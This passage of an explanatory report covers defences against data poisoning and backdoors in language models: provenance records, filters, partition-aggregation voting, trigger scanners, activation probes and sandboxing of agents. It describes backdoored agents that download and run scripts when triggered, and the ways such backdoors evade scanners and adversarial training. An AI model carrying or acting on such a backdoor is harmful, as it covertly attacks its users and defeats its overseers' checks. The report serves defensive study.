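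The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for poisoned text, and ordinary users wouldn't notice a backdoor that only a secret trigger activates.

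## How can a developer find or blunt poisoned data?

A developer usually can't tell whether anyone has tried to poison a model, so a defence has to work without knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

### Knowing where the data came from

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on training data. That advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends keeping a signed record of where each piece of data came from and how it has changed since. It says the record should be append-only, so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. It also advises developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

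Such a record is most useful after someone has found poison, because the developer can look up what else came from the same source. It can't show that a page was free of poison when the crawler collected it. Hashes can't show this either. They protect a list of pictures against people who buy expired domains, because the list's maintainers saw the original files, but a crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with, as the guidance acknowledges.

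For crawled data, the guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. But one organisation can run many sites, as the Pravda network does, and a rule like this would also discard any text that only one site has published.

The guidance recommends that organisations avoid crawled data if they can't check it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses this advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of them could manage without crawled data, but the developer of a general chatbot probably couldn't.

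The NSA advises adding clean data to outnumber the poison, so that the model "forgets" it. This looks doubtful for backdoors, because extra clean data made little difference in experiments by Souly and colleagues. It may still help against false claims that the clean data contradicts.

### What a filter has to catch

Deduplication keeps one copy of each document, and stricter versions also remove near-copies. It would probably have removed most of the heavily repeated poison that Zhang and colleagues used to favour one product over another, but it didn't stop the planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues.

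Quality filters remove far more text. In the same simulation, they removed nearly 95% of the poison but lowered its share of the remaining data by only about a quarter, because they also removed most of the pages with ordinary comments. Although the filters can barely distinguish poison from clean text, they are a considerable defence against attacks that depend on the number of poisons, but they do little against attacks that depend on the poisoning rate.

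Suppose an attacker gets $N$ poisons into the raw data, and the attack fails if no more than $m$ remain. The filter then has to remove at least this share of them:

$$1-\frac{m}{N}$$

Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which were too few for the attack to work in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, so even a mediocre filter might have stopped it. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the raw data, the developer has to remove 96% of them to get down to 100, and if the attacker gets 25,000 in, the developer has to remove 99.6%.

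The results in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggest that a filter could be worth having even if it doesn't catch nearly all the poison, although the paper argues that it needs to. In single runs with the rare-string trigger, cutting the poison by 90% lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, and a filter that removed 90% of the poison at random could do the same. Removing the backdoor completely may be much harder, and the researchers didn't test lower poisoning rates with the more effective trigger, the ordinary file path.

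A filter's false alarms matter too. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset Souly and colleagues used holds about 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would discard 2.6 million. Developers may accept that loss, because they already discard most of what they crawl. But even if the filter also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 10,000 would be poisoned. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person more than 20 working years, so the developer might remove the poison without learning of the attack.

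Fine-tuning data is easier to check. The recipe based on Olmo 3 uses 2.1 million examples. A detector with the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 21,000 of them, which a small team could read in a few weeks.

Measured detection rates can be very low. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, ran several scanners on 100 prompts for each type of trigger. The best detection rate was 70%, from one scanner on one type of trigger, and most other combinations were close to zero. Filters that compare features did much better on image classifiers, but there the developer had labels to compare the features with.

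Ordinary quality scores can still help against poison that never contains the wanted text, as the low ratings of the *Winter Soldier* poisons showed.

### Letting separately trained models vote

Some training methods come with a guarantee that a limited amount of poison can't change the answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe one for classifiers:

1. Assign every training example to one of $k$ groups, using a hash of the example itself. Adding a poison then can't move any other example to a different group.
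2. Train a separate model on each group. Fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that the same group always produces exactly the same model.
3. Give each new input to all the models and choose the class with the most votes.

One added poison changes one group, and so affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and ties count against the winner, the answer is safe from

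$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added poisons. Suppose 1,000 models vote and the result is 701 to 200, with the other 99 votes going to other classes. Then $\rho=250$. Even if 250 poisons each turned a different model, the winner would still lead by 451 to 450.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and can write the poisons in any way. An altered example counts as two changes, because it can leave one group and join another, so the same vote withstands only 125 altered examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger alone can't fool models trained on clean data.

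The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many examples an attacker can add or delete while the method still guarantees a correct answer for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
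|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Digits are so easy to classify that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still vote accurately. On CIFAR-10, adding models weakens the guarantee, because weak models disagree and the winning label's lead shrinks. With 1,000 models, the vote is right on fewer than half of the images, so the last column has no entry for that case.

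A much better guarantee of this kind may not exist. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), deep partition aggregation with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture holds.

A vote of $k$ models can withstand at most about $k/2$ poisons, so a developer would need at least 500 language models to withstand 250 poisoned documents, and more if the models sometimes disagreed. If the developer split the largest dataset used by Souly and colleagues among 1,000 models, each would get 260 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the size of the model they trained on it. Training 1,000 models of the original size at the same ratio would take 1,000 separate datasets as large as the original and 1,000 times the computing power. All the models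 would also have to run for each token of a reply.

The vote is also less decisive for text, because many words can continue a sentence, whereas a traffic sign has only one correct class. The models would often split their votes even without any poison.

Voting might be more practical for preference data, because a dishonest rater controls only labels and a reward model doesn't have to run after the chatbot is finished. Levine and Feizi also describe a version of voting for attackers who can change only labels, where all the models share the unlabelled examples. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy, and at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. Nobody in these studies tried voting with reward models, and it would protect only against the raters, not against poison in the text that the models share.

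The NSA recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. That holds only if the models learned from different data, since several chatbots trained on the same web crawl could all have the same backdoor.

### Searching a model for its trigger

A company that downloads a finished model can't filter the training data, but it can examine the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that requires only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It works because models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned data.

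The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to respond to, the model often writes out text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 poisoned versions of one small model. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger.

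Next, the scanner searches the outputs for short strings that recur, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones, which leaves a manageable list of candidates. Trying every combination of tokens would be impractical because many vocabularies have more than 32,000 tokens.

Finally, the scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. One involves attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the scanner computes

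$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The first sign of a real trigger is low average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. This attention tends to be low because the model processes a real trigger almost separately from the request. The second sign is a drop in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. A model that would choose evenly among eight openings has an entropy of 3 bits, which falls to 0 if the trigger makes one opening certain. The third sign is a large difference between the outputs with and without the candidate.

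The scanner only has to find part of the trigger. In tests with a five-token trigger, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. Other models needed more of the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When the backdoor instead made models write insecure code, which varies between requests, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

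Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner can't examine models that are available only through an online service. Microsoft tested it on models with at most 14 billion parameters and on backdoors introduced through fine-tuning. A model may memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly when they are scattered through pretraining, and those documents don't follow the chat format that the scanner uses to extract poisoned data.

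A trigger that is a topic instead of a string seems harder to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to people obsessed with a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used only one sampling setting and 30-token texts, so it casts doubt on the scanner's first step but doesn't show that the whole scanner would fail.

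Qin, Hua and colleagues tried working backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. They looked for changes to the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) that would make it take the action without the trigger. They then compared those changes with features of the model that people can interpret. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A developer who doesn't know which action to look for would face an even harder problem.

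### Watching the activations

A developer can also watch for signs of a backdoor while the model is running, without knowing the trigger. One tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes learned from general pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger.

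Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a developer seldom has. This is a good objection to using probes as a test before release, but it matters less for monitoring, because an attacker, or a user by accident, will supply the trigger. However, researchers built the models in these experiments to have backdoors, and a probe may do worse on a backdoor that came from scattered pretraining documents.

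*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of a large set. Some features separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detects the trigger didn't necessarily stop the language switching. Removing certain other features did suppress it. Detecting a backdoor and disabling it may therefore require different parts of the network. The researchers found these features using the trigger, which a developer checking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

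*LoRAScan* (2026) screens inputs to models fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed. It looks for unusual spikes in the adapter's activations. In a test with 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered ones and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones. ONION, an older detector, rejected 72.1% of the triggered inputs and accepted 94.4% of the clean ones.

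Half of the inputs in that test contained a trigger, a far larger share than a real chatbot would receive. If 10 in a million requests contained one, LoRAScan would probably catch all 10 but would also reject about 34,000 ordinary requests. A developer could send rejected requests to a second model instead of refusing them, but would need to trust that the second model is clean.

### Training the backdoor away

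A developer who suspects a backdoor can keep training the model on clean data. The post-training experiments showed that this can weaken a backdoor or leave it dormant, and it works far better when the developer knows which behaviour to train against.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Targeted latent adversarial training alters the model's activations instead of its inputs until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in the models tested, this made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. None of these methods can prove that a backdoor is gone.

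### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that monitoring an agent's actions is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, and the developer can step in at that point. The paper proposes several safeguards but tests none of them.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. A sandbox isolates it from the user's files and other systems. An allow-list restricts it to approved operations, and a separate classifier can screen each command before it runs. The agent can also ask a person to confirm anything risky.

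The backdoored agent in that study tries to download a script and run it. If the developer has blocked connections to unknown servers, the download fails even though the model issued the command. The block works equally well when nobody has discovered the trigger, and it also protects against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes.

A strict allow-list would block some of an agent's legitimate work, because an agent that sets up software needs to download files. Asking the user to confirm each command keeps the agent flexible, but the user has to recognise one bad command among many similar good ones. People who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them.

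The NSA also recommends monitoring a system's inputs and outputs, and treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of an attack. This monitoring could reveal poison that worsens the model's overall performance, but probably not a backdoor.

Safeguards on a chatbot's actions also don't prevent harm caused by its text. A chatbot needs no special permissions to recommend the wrong product or repeat a false medical claim, and the user may have no reason to doubt the answer.
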